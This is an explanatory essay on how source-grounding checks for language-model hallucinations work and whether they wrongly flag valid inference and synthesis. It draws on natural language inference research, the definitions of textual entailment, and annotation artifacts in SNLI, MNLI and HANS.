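# Do source-grounding checks penalize valid inference and synthesis?

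## How a source-grounding check works and where it can go wrong

Language models often answer from a supplied text, such as a report to summarise, a page of search results or a company's help pages. A source-grounding check compares the answer with that source, claim by claim, and flags each claim the source does not support. It is meant to catch hallucinations, which are plausible statements with no basis in the source. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer these checks as cloud services that can screen a chatbot's reply before the customer reads it, and researchers rank models by how often their answers pass.

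The difficulty is deciding what counts as "support". A good answer rarely just repeats its source. It may calculate a percentage, add common knowledge, or draw a conclusion from two passages pages apart. A check that looks for each statement in the text may flag all of these along with fabrications. Whether source-grounding checks wrongly penalise valid inference and synthesis depends partly on how the checks behave and partly on what the reader of a flag wants to know. An editor who wants nothing in a summary beyond the original can accept a very strict check, but someone who wants to find out whether a model is honest may need a different one.

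### One source, six claims

Two sentences are enough to show the problem:

> The Leeds clinic opened in March 2019. By December 2024 it had treated 1,200 patients, 300 of them from outside the city.

Suppose a model that has read this makes six claims about the clinic.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the text |
|---|---|
| "The clinic opened its doors in March 2019" | Nothing except the meaning of the words; it is a paraphrase |
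| "Three quarters of its patients came from the city" | Arithmetic: 1,200 − 300 = 900, and 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% |
| "The clinic is in northern England" | A fact of geography, and the assumption that a "Leeds clinic" stands in Leeds |
| "It treated patients during the pandemic" | The dates of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the assumption that the clinic stayed open for at least part of it |
| "It is popular" | A standard of popularity, and some other clinic to compare it with |
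| "It has 40 staff" | Another source |

The paraphrase and the staff figure are easy to classify, but people disagree about the four claims between them. The pandemic claim is uncertain because the source gives only an opening date and a patient total almost six years later. The clinic could have closed in early 2020 and treated all its patients before or after the emergency. Most readers would think this unlikely, but it is consistent with the text. The popularity claim is uncertain for a different reason. The clinic treated 1,200 patients over 69 months, or about 17 a month, which might be a lot for a rare-disease clinic but very few for a walk-in centre.

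### From an answer to a verdict

A check starts by dividing the answer into units, and how it does so determines how much of the answer one error can cause to fail. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) prompt a small language model to copy out every factual claim word for word, even implausible ones, so that later steps test what the answer asserted. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents for the model to answer from) describes a simpler method, in which each sentence counts as one claim and the source must entail all of it. With a source text about the film *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" therefore fails, although Winslet did star.

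Next, the check looks for relevant passages. In *SummaC*, an early and influential method for checking summaries, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) pair every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the document. They do this because the scoring model, when given a whole document and a whole summary at once, assigned a 91% probability of support to a summary whose last sentence had no basis in the document. Scoring the sentences in pairs clearly exposed the error.

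But small passages make synthesis harder to verify. The pandemic claim draws on the opening date in the first sentence about the clinic and the patient count in the second, so a check that compares claims with single sentences never uses both at once. Oukelmoun and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the source at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which gives at most 31 passages per claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, uses a stricter design. It allows a "supported" verdict only if the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, the verdict becomes "not enough information". A conclusion that two passages support only jointly could easily fail this test.

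The comparison itself often falls to a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text bears on another. The passage serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The model divides a probability of 1 among three labels: *entailment* (the hypothesis follows from the premise), *contradiction* (the premise rules it out) and *neutral* (neither). How tightly a hypothesis must follow is itself in dispute, and in practice a model picks up its answer from the labelled examples in its training data. The score of claim *j* is the best entailment probability that any passage *k* yields:

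$$s_j = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{passage}_k, \text{claim}_j)$$

The check flags any claim that scores below a threshold, which is set by convention. Oukelmoun and colleagues use 0.5 for their final score, and Google Cloud's default for citing a source is 0.6.

Last comes a verdict on the whole answer. One method averages the scores of its *n* claims, as Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, does for a benchmark of detection methods. The other lets the worst claim decide:

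$$S_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_j s_j$$

With the second formula, the answer passes only if every claim clears the threshold. The two formulas can give very different results even for short texts. In an example from Laban and colleagues, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average of 0.67 passes at a threshold of 0.5, but the minimum of 0.04 would fail at any practical threshold.

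Some evidence supports judging an answer by its worst sentence. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses a different signal, how much a sentence's likelihood changes when the source is present, but it also has to combine sentence scores into one score for the answer. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with marked errors, using the worst sentence's score instead of the mean raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.814. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer ranks as worse than a randomly chosen clean one. On another collection, RAGBench, the change made no significant difference.

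Google's public ranking of models applies the strict rule but replaces the NLI model with a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to assess whether the source supports the claims. The ranking, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), counts a whole answer as inaccurate if it contains a single ungrounded claim. An answer could pass this test by saying almost nothing, so a second test disqualifies replies such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

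When a judge model does the check, its prompt defines what counts as support, and prompts differ. The template that Jacovi and colleagues chose for two of their three judges demands "straightforward, indisputable evidence" in the source and forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". People might disagree about what is trivial. A British person might think it trivial that Leeds is in northern England, while a Brazilian might not. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for judge models, contains a more permissive prompt, which counts reasonable inferences as grounded, along with synthesis across several statements, even where no single sentence states the conclusion.

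AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a check that Amazon's cloud business sells, describes two tiers. In the Classic tier, which is the default, anything the source does not state lowers the score, "including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". The Standard tier allows for responses that contain reasoning. The product's default setting therefore penalizes inference by design, though whether it blocks a response depends on the customer's threshold.

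### What the neutral label contains

The correct label for the claim that the clinic employs 40 people is neutral, because the source neither entails nor contradicts it. The label is the same whether the figure is true and the model picked it up from the clinic's website during training, or the model made it up, because the check compares only the claim and the passage. The source does contradict the claim "The clinic opened in 2021".

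Faithfulness is agreement with the given source, and factual correctness is agreement with the world. "Opened in March 2019" is faithful but false if the source has the date wrong, and the figure of 40 staff is unfaithful even if it is correct, because the source doesn't give it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, defines a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a body of evidence, so the verdict can change when the evidence changes from the supplied document to general world knowledge. Laban and colleagues had already described a summary with true background information as "accurate but inconsistent". *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an evaluation of questions that a supplied text answers only in part, is just as firm: "An added claim counts even when it is true."

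Product manuals are less careful to separate groundedness from factual accuracy. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* defines ungrounded output as information that is "non-factual or inaccurate" compared with the source. Its worked examples are all contradictions, such as a summary that gives the patient's name as Kevin where the source has Jane, or one that puts the Battle of Hastings in 1065. Microsoft has described the model behind the service as an NLI model with the usual three outcomes, so neutral claims must also arise in use, but the examples don't cover this harder case.

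How much the blur matters depends on what the neutral class contains in practice. For the summarisers of 2020, it contained mostly errors. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which distort what the document contains, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material that a reader cannot directly infer from it, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Laban and colleagues relied on that result when they labelled both kinds "inconsistent", and with those models the shortcut did little harm. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) later pointed out that correct additions could improve summaries, and that hardly anyone had tried to evaluate them.

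Models have improved much since, but a claim's absence from the source is still a warning sign. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from models that search the web and found that at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the model had cited or retrieved. Those claims had the lowest average score for factual correctness. This is weaker evidence than the 90% error rate of 2020 because an average score doesn't show what share of the unsupported claims were false. They may include sound conclusions as well as facts the model recalled imperfectly.

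Some checks try to distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, but then give both the same verdict. Oukelmoun and colleagues score a claim by subtracting its highest contradiction probability from its highest entailment probability, and reject the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. They give an example with illustrative values, based on a news story about a light-rail extension. The claim that the mayor opposed the plan, when the story has her praising it, scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The claim that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by reading the score breakdown, but a program that acts on the verdict can't.

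### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a flag on a claim that meets the standard the check is meant to apply, and a miss is a claim that fails that standard but isn't flagged. A flag on "northern England" is correct if the text must state everything, but it is a false alarm if the standard allows ordinary geographical knowledge. Published error rates therefore measure agreement with one set of human labels, made under one set of instructions.

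Within such a set, fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts on answers that people had labelled. Cheng, Jacovi, Globerson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, with newer judges and a slightly revised prompt. The GPT-5 miss rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge and prompt | Sound answers flagged | Faulty answers passed |
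|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one verdict on the whole answer | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, strict, sentence by sentence | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, the same with a second look | 39% | 18% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 7% | 72% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 27% | 32% |

Each test contains only dozens of faulty answers, so the right-hand column is rough, and stronger judges now exist. A more serious limit here is that the people who wrote the test requests were told to avoid mathematical and logical reasoning. The false alarms in the table therefore arose on comparatively easy material and cannot show how the same judges would treat a statement such as "three quarters of its patients came from the city".

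Oukelmoun and colleagues deliberately accept false alarms because missing an error is more serious in an audit. Their check caught 96% to 100% of faulty news summaries, but only 58% to 64% of the news summaries it flagged were faulty according to human labels. For dialogue summaries, just over a fifth of those flagged were faulty. Some false alarms don't involve inference. Splitting a text into pieces can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and Oukelmoun and colleagues report that this produces spurious contradictions.

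A check that tolerates details missing from the reference can also let errors through. In one experiment, *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of panels of judge models, appended errors to sound claims. The reference text neither contained nor contradicted these additions. A grounded check for consistency with the reference accepted all 300 clean claims, but also 42 of the 300 corrupted ones.

Error rates that look tolerable for single sentences add up over a long answer. Let *a* be the chance that a check wrongly flags a sound sentence, and suppose that errors strike independently. The chance that a sound answer of *n* sentences gets at least one flag is

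$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

If the check wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences (*a* = 5%) and each answer has 20 sentences (*n* = 20), a rule that fails the whole answer for one flagged sentence would fail 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of flawless answers. To hold that figure to 5%, the check could wrongly flag only about one sound sentence in 390. Averaging the sentence scores is much more lenient. An answer with one sentence scored 0 and nineteen scored 1 still gets 0.95.

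A check's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it tends to flag inferences, its false alarms will cluster in answers with many inferences. Fewer than 64% of sound answers would then fail, but most of the failures would be among the answers with the most reasoning.

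## What it can mean for a text to support a claim

Researchers have argued for two decades about how closely a claim must follow from a text for the text to support it. The argument began with a series of contests called Recognising Textual Entailment, in which entrants built programs to determine whether a hypothesis followed from a short text. Researchers now call this task natural language inference.

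### A typical reader as the measure

In logic, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the text is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), point out that this definition assumes words keep fixed meanings in every context, and that language researchers have rarely if ever tested programs against it. Ido Dagan and his colleagues, who started the textual entailment contests, used a looser definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most probably true". They assumed that this reader has an ordinary understanding of the language and the background knowledge most people share.

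Their definition is looser than logical entailment because it lets the reader add facts that the text lacks and requires only that the claim be likely, not certain.

The use of background knowledge needs a limit, because a reader who already knows that a hypothesis is true could "infer" it from any text. NIST, the US standards agency that ran the later contests, set one in its guidelines for annotators, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011). Under these, a hypothesis may follow from the text and background knowledge together, but not from the knowledge alone. "Global warming causes permafrost's shrinking" therefore supports "Ice is melting in the Arctic", since a reader who knows what permafrost is can infer the second from the first. The remark that "the problem is man-made" does not support "The ice is melting in the Antarctic". The context made clear that the problem was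 the melting ice, so the hypothesis was true, but the remark itself contributed nothing towards it.

Another ruling bears on synthesis. In one text, somebody expects a trial to start on December 16, and the hypothesis is that the defendant went to court that day. A different document in the collection confirmed that the trial had begun on time, but the correct answer was still no, because trial dates often slip and annotators could not use that document. This rule is reasonable in a contest about what one sentence supports. In a check that compares a summary with one passage at a time, it would exclude every conclusion that needs one fact from each of two documents.

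### What an author is answerable for

In *Local Textual Inference*, the linguists Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) thought the organisers had given annotators too much discretion. They proposed sorting inferences by what makes an author responsible for them.

| Kind of inference | Example | Why a reader may draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night", so he was in Baghdad on Sunday night | The meanings of the words guarantee it |
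| Conventional implicature, which here includes presupposition | "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right", so Bush was right | The author takes it for granted without asserting it |
| Conversational implicature | "Some soldiers were killed", so not all of them were | A cooperative author who knew that all had died would have written "all" |
| Limited world knowledge | An event took place in Baghdad, so it took place in Iraq | The fact is stable and widely known |

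Conventional implicatures survive negation. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the author to the claim that Bush was right. Conventional implicatures can also depend on very small differences in wording. An author who writes "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" vouches for the claim that Ames was a successful spy, but one who writes "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. A check that measured only how many words a claim shares with its source would miss this difference.

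Conversational implicatures are weaker, because an author can cancel one without contradiction, as in "Some soldiers were killed. In fact we fear that all of them are dead." Zaenen and her co-authors were still willing to count them in a contest that used isolated sentences, provided the sentence itself didn't cancel them.

Zaenen and colleagues had the most trouble with world knowledge, and they found the contest's own answers inconsistent. One text mentions cows with "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease", and the official answer was TRUE for the hypothesis that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. To reach that answer, a reader must know what BSE stands for, and the letters can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. Another text describes Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana, talking in a way that gives meaning to "his 'Teen Spirit'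 coda". The official answer was FALSE for the hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. Zaenen and colleagues complained that the annotators could use their knowledge of a disease's full name but not of a song's.

The first text explicitly equates BSE with mad cow disease, while the second only hints that the song belongs to the band. That difference might justify the different answers, but the definition did not tell annotators to use it, and a program that learned from both answers would have had no consistent rule to learn.

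### Manning's objection

According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argued in 2006 against prescriptive definitions of which inferences a context justifies. He wanted annotation tasks that untrained people would find natural, and programs that model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures.

The abstract of a talk he gave that April at Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense is needed. In his example, Romano Prodi and George Bush meet to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US, and a reader should be able to conclude that the US has farming subsidies. Most people would see this at once, even if they didn't know that a linguist might call it a presupposition.

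Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied that circumscribing an inference is not the same as excluding it. In their earlier paper, they had indeed kept both kinds of implicature and called it "pointless" to bar facts such as Baghdad's being in Iraq. They wanted an explicit account of which knowledge counted, and in a more developed task they would have separated the inferences an author can cancel from those an author cannot. The two sides therefore disagreed less about which conclusions to accept than about whether anyone needs to record the grounds for accepting them. Source-grounding checks raise the same question, because a bare "supported" doesn't show the user whether the claim rests on the source's words or on an assumption the judge supplied.

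In *Did It Happen?* (2012), de Marneffe, Manning and Potts later tested how readers judge sentences when they are free to use world knowledge and consider how reliable the source is. The sentences came from a news collection whose original annotators had to ignore both. Under those rules, "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" leaves open whether he did, since people can say false things. A reader who sees the sentence in the *New York Times* will normally conclude that he resigned. For each of 642 sentences, ten untrained readers judged whether the event had happened or would happen, choosing among seven labels from certainly true to certainly false. At least six of the ten agreed on 78% of the sentences, and all ten agreed on 26%. The sample had unusually many events that the original annotators had marked as merely probable or possible, so readers would probably agree more often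 on ordinary news. Even so, "what a typical reader would infer" seems to be a range of judgments rather than a single answer.

By contrast, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, wanted inferences with every premise written down. They took 150 pairs that the third contest had marked as entailments, gave each to three experts in logic or linguistics, and asked them to look for missing premises. After reviewing the replies, they accepted only 44 pairs unchanged. Another 64 needed a reasonable premise that the text lacked, and they judged the remaining 42 to be wrong.

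One of the 64 concerns a skater named Carl Smith, who fell into a coma. On August 8 his parents consented to doctors turning off his life support, and the hypothesis is that he died on August 8. Inferring this requires assuming that the doctors turned it off the same day and that he died when they did.

The experts didn't always agree on whether an inference lacked a premise or was wrong. In another pair, the text describes Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that the company owns the brand. All three experts noticed that making a product isn't the same as owning its brand, but two answered "yes, if" and supplied the missing premise, while the third answered no.

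Of the 42 pairs that they judged wrong, 12 involved treating somebody's claim as a fact. In one, the premise is that the British Medical Association has warned that mental health problems are rising among children, and the hypothesis is that they are rising. Readers take the same step with the *New York Times*. De Marneffe and colleagues regard it as part of normal understanding, while Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis regard it as an appeal to authority. A check that flags a summary for dropping "the company said" applies the stricter standard, and whether the flag is a false alarm depends on which view the user holds.

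### From "would infer" to "would be justified in inferring"

Neither camp had shown that its notion of support could survive awkward cases. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), tried one definition after another and looked for counterexamples to each. They began with three from logic:

$$\text{material: } T \supset H \qquad \text{strict: } \Box(T \supset H) \qquad \text{relevant: strict, and the deduction uses } T$$

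A material implication is false only when the text is true and the hypothesis is false. If entailment were material implication, every text would entail every true hypothesis, so "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas".

T strictly implies H if T cannot be true while H is false (the box means "necessarily"). The sentence about Albany therefore does not strictly imply the one about Austin, since Texas could have chosen another capital. But a text that contradicts itself can never be true, so it strictly implies everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Every text also strictly implies any hypothesis that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not".

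Strict implication is also too narrow. Most people would agree that "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France". Yet Paris could come to belong to another country, so the first sentence could be true and the second false. Defining support through belief doesn't solve this, because someone who thinks Paris is in Italy can believe there are Algerians in Paris without believing there are any in France.

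Relevant implication adds the condition that the deduction must use the text. This rules out the empty truth about El Paso, but it still excludes the Algerian example, because relevant implication requires strict implication. It also counts a set of axioms as support for a theorem that takes a hundred steps to derive from them. Korman and colleagues consider this a fault, because a page that only lists the axioms doesn't help someone who asks a search engine whether a theorem of arithmetic is true.

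Their reason is good for search engines but weaker for checks on a model's answers. A model that correctly derives a theorem from the axioms in its source has invented nothing, and its conclusion must be true if the source is. But the axioms don't support the theorem if the standard is what a typical reader could infer. A check that applied this standard perfectly would therefore penalise some valid deductions, unless it took account of the steps the model wrote out.

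Dagan and his colleagues' definition easily covers the example of the Algerians, because typical readers know where Paris is, but it needed several revisions. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now", so the inference has to start from the text's content and not from the experience of reading it. The bigger revision concerns the words "would infer". The text "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" plainly supports the hypothesis that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think of that hypothesis, and most have never heard of the condition. Korman and his colleagues therefore ask whether the reader *would be justified* in making the inference, given what the reader knows. They note that a smaller revision would be to imagine a reader who sees both the text and the hypothesis, and that Dagan may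 have meant this all along.

The change suits checking models, which often reach conclusions a typical reader would not have thought of. Such conclusions may still be sound, and the word "justified" focuses the check on their grounds.

They also removed the words "most probably" because of a raffle example. If John entered a million-ticket raffle, he most probably lost. But somebody had to win, and nothing in the text rules out John. In their view, a reader may infer that John probably lost but not, without qualification, that he lost.

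This is harder to accept, because probability alone can't explain which inferences Korman and colleagues accept. They agree that "Most of the passengers survived" supports "Some of the passengers died". But writers sometimes use "most" when they don't know what happened to the rest, surely more often than one time in a million. So they accept the less certain inference and reject the more certain one. Many people share these intuitions, but the definition doesn't explain them and would be hard to turn into a numerical threshold.

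Their final version defines support relative to a group of readers. A text supports a hypothesis for a group if a typical member who read the text would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from it. Readers can infer a hypothesis without believing it. For example, they can infer from "The moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese, although both statements are false. A claim that is faithful to a wrong source can therefore still be supported in this sense.

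### Passages, additions and chains

This kind of support differs from strict entailment in ways that affect any check that splits a source into parts or reasons in steps.

Whether a text supports a claim depends on context, including who is reading. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" supports "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, but not for people who have never heard of the town. A check has no defined reader unless its designers choose one. Context also includes the surrounding text, which a check may need to judge a sentence correctly. NIST told its annotators to read each sentence within its document, so "Forty-eight people died" could support a claim about the number killed in a particular attack. "This plane can carry 600 people" could not support a claim about the Airbus A380, because the previous sentence showed that the plane was a Boeing 747.

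Support is also nonmonotonic: adding to a text can remove support for a claim. Korman and his co-authors quote the children's book *The Giving Tree*: "And the tree was happy. But not really." The first sentence alone supports the claim that the tree was happy, but the two together do not. Under strict entailment, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. The scoring rule that takes the highest entailment probability from any passage behaves the same way, because an extra passage can't lower the maximum. Suppose the clinic's report added, in a later passage, that the building was shut from January 2020 until the summer of 2023. The claim that it treated patients during the pandemic would lose its support, but a score based only on the opening date and the patient total wouldn't change.

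Subtracting the strongest contradiction, as Oukelmoun and colleagues do, would catch some of these cases, but it can also penalize accurate summaries. In another example from Korman and colleagues, a witness testifies that he was at a friend's house at 7:30, then later testifies that he was at the gym at 7:30. Korman and colleagues hold that the transcript supports each statement, even though nobody should believe both. A summary that accurately reported the first statement could fail the check because the second contradicts it.

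Finally, support is not transitive. A may support B, and B may support C, without A supporting C. The hundred-step proof shows this: a reader can follow each step from the one before, but can't see the theorem in the axioms. No certainty leaks away in a valid proof, so a check that verified every step could safely accept the conclusion. With steps that are only likely, it could not. If each of five steps has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are right is

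$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If each step in a chain of inference has a 0.9 probability of holding given the steps before it, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 0.48 after seven steps. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the chain no longer makes it likely. A check that approved the conclusion because every step met a threshold of 0.9 would therefore be far too lenient. If a check instead ignored the steps and compared the conclusion directly with the source, it would tend to reject valid proofs along with weak chains.

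### A ladder of standards

The table lists the positions from strictest to most permissive. The last column gives the claim about the Leeds clinic that each position accepts but any stricter position rejects.

| Standard | Admits | Excludes | Clinic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Paraphrase | Calculation and deduction | It opened its doors in March 2019 |
| Strict entailment | Arithmetic and deductions of any length | Every outside fact, however familiar | Three quarters of its patients came from the city |
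| Entailment with common knowledge | Facts that the intended readers share | Specialist and local facts | It is in northern England |
| Entailment with any true knowledge | Facts from maps, registers or expert literature | Good guesses, and claims that outside knowledge settles alone | It is popular, if figures from similar clinics and an agreed standard show this |
| Justified but uncertain inference | Conclusions that a careful reader would draw but that could be false | Claims for which the source gives no reason | It treated patients during the pandemic |

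The arithmetic claim belongs on the second rung only if the numbers in the source are exact. Zaenen and colleagues classify the step from "she has four children" to "she has no more than four" as a conversational implicature. If "1,200 patients" and "300 of them" likewise mean *at least* that many, the share from the city might not be 75%. Nearly everyone would read the numbers in a clinic's report as exact, but a check that doesn't allow for implicature would have to flag the claim.

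Common knowledge depends on the group. "Northern England" is on the third rung for British readers but on the fourth for readers who have never heard of Leeds.

The fourth rung needs a further restriction beyond NIST's rule that knowledge alone must not establish the claim. Suppose the clinic does have 40 staff. Then "if this source is accurate, the clinic has 40 staff" is a true material implication, simply because its second half is true. NIST's rule allows this statement because it doesn't establish the staff figure by itself, but combined with the source, it does. Any true claim could be supported this way, and a check for faithfulness would become a check for factual correctness. To prevent this, a check on the fourth rung should accept only facts that somebody could establish without first finding out whether the claim is true. The staff figure would then not count as supported on any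 rung, even if it is correct.

The top rung relaxes the requirement of certainty, whereas the two below it relax the limit on outside knowledge. A standard can relax one without the other. Dagan and his colleagues accept uncertain conclusions but allow only common knowledge, so they would accept the pandemic claim and might reject one that needed a medical register. A court might instead accept an expert's facts but no guesswork. Existing checks vary just as widely. Amazon's default tier is close to restatement, the strict prompt in Google's ranking falls between the second and third rungs, and the *RankJudge* prompt is near the top.

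## What natural language inference datasets teach a checker

An NLI model learns what counts as support from labelled pairs of sentences, so its standard depends on how people wrote and labelled those pairs. Developers have mostly used two large collections, SNLI and MNLI, and the way people built them could lead a model to reject sound conclusions.

### Three sentences per premise

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they built SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). They could use the caption and "what you know about the world".

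In the instructions' example, a worker given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" could write "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to make MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including novels, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls.

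This procedure never requires a difficult inference. The easiest way to write something definitely true is to say less than the premise does, as with "animals outdoors", while something that might be true is easiest to write by adding a detail, such as the stick. In one MNLI pair, the premise mentions 8 million in emergency housing relief, and the neutral sentence adds that the money wasn't enough. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such pairs could learn that added content means "neutral", even though a sound conclusion also adds content, at least on the surface.

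The pattern has exceptions. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and the entailed sentence says that at least three people are there, which requires adding the woman to the two men. Bowman and colleagues also found that the pairs depend fairly heavily on common sense. So a model trained on them should accept more than paraphrase, though its training included few longer deductions.

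The word "definitely" also sets a stricter standard than "most probably true," the phrase Dagan and his colleagues used. The claim that the Leeds clinic treated patients during the pandemic is neutral under the stricter standard, so a model that learned these labels perfectly would flag it.

### Guessing the label without the source

Workers' habits left clues to the correct label in the sentences they wrote. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it couldn't test whether a hypothesis followed from its premise. It still labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, against a baseline of about 35%.

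To find the clues, they measured how much more often each word appears with a label than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

Words such as "nobody" and "never" point to contradiction. Neutral hypotheses contain more adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives, and clauses that give a cause or purpose. They also tend to be longer. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

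In MNLI, "popular" is one of the words associated with the neutral label. A model trained on MNLI could therefore lean towards flagging "The clinic is popular" regardless of the source. The flag would be right for the two-sentence source about the clinic. If the source instead described long waiting lists and compared the clinic with its neighbours, the claim might be sound, but the word would still push the score towards neutral.

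Gururangan and colleagues then tested three of the strongest NLI models of the time. The best scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 73% on the rest. On one of the MNLI test sets it scored 88% and 64%. The models probably used the same clues as the classifier, although the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

These results suggest that a checker may wrongly flag a sound conclusion that is long or gives a reason, and may pass an unsupported claim that is short and vague. But the experiment didn't count errors in each direction, and no single word explains much, since "because" appears in only 4% of MNLI's neutral training sentences and "popular" in 0.7%.

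More recent work also suggests that the clues for neutral are relatively weak. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only SNLI's hypotheses had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradiction but only 0.62 for neutral. The paper lists "outside" among the words that signal neutral, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had found that it signals entailment, so a list of suspect words from one model may not apply to another.

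Having language models write the examples doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in three datasets written this way. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the others than on SNLI, perhaps because the language models write in similar ways.

### Familiar words in the wrong order

Another shortcut involves comparing the words of the two sentences while ignoring how they fit together. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis with no new words is an entailment about 96% of the time:

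$$\frac{8.8}{8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2} \approx 0.96$$

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS to find out whether models relied on this. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Every hypothesis uses words from its premise, but half of them don't follow from it. The table shows results for BERT, a leading language model of the time, after training on MNLI. Random guessing would score 50%.

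| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 98% | 16% |

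BERT accepted nearly everything. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves of the test, so they probably weren't using the shortcuts.

HANS is mainly evidence that a source-grounding check will miss unsupported claims. A summary that reverses who paid whom could pass because all its words appear in the source. When the premise only reported that somebody had said or believed something, BERT treated the reported statement as fact 78% of the time. Such a model would rarely flag a summary for dropping "the company said", whether or not its user wanted the flag. HANS can't show how often the model would reject a valid conclusion that uses words not in the source, because the dataset contains no such conclusions.

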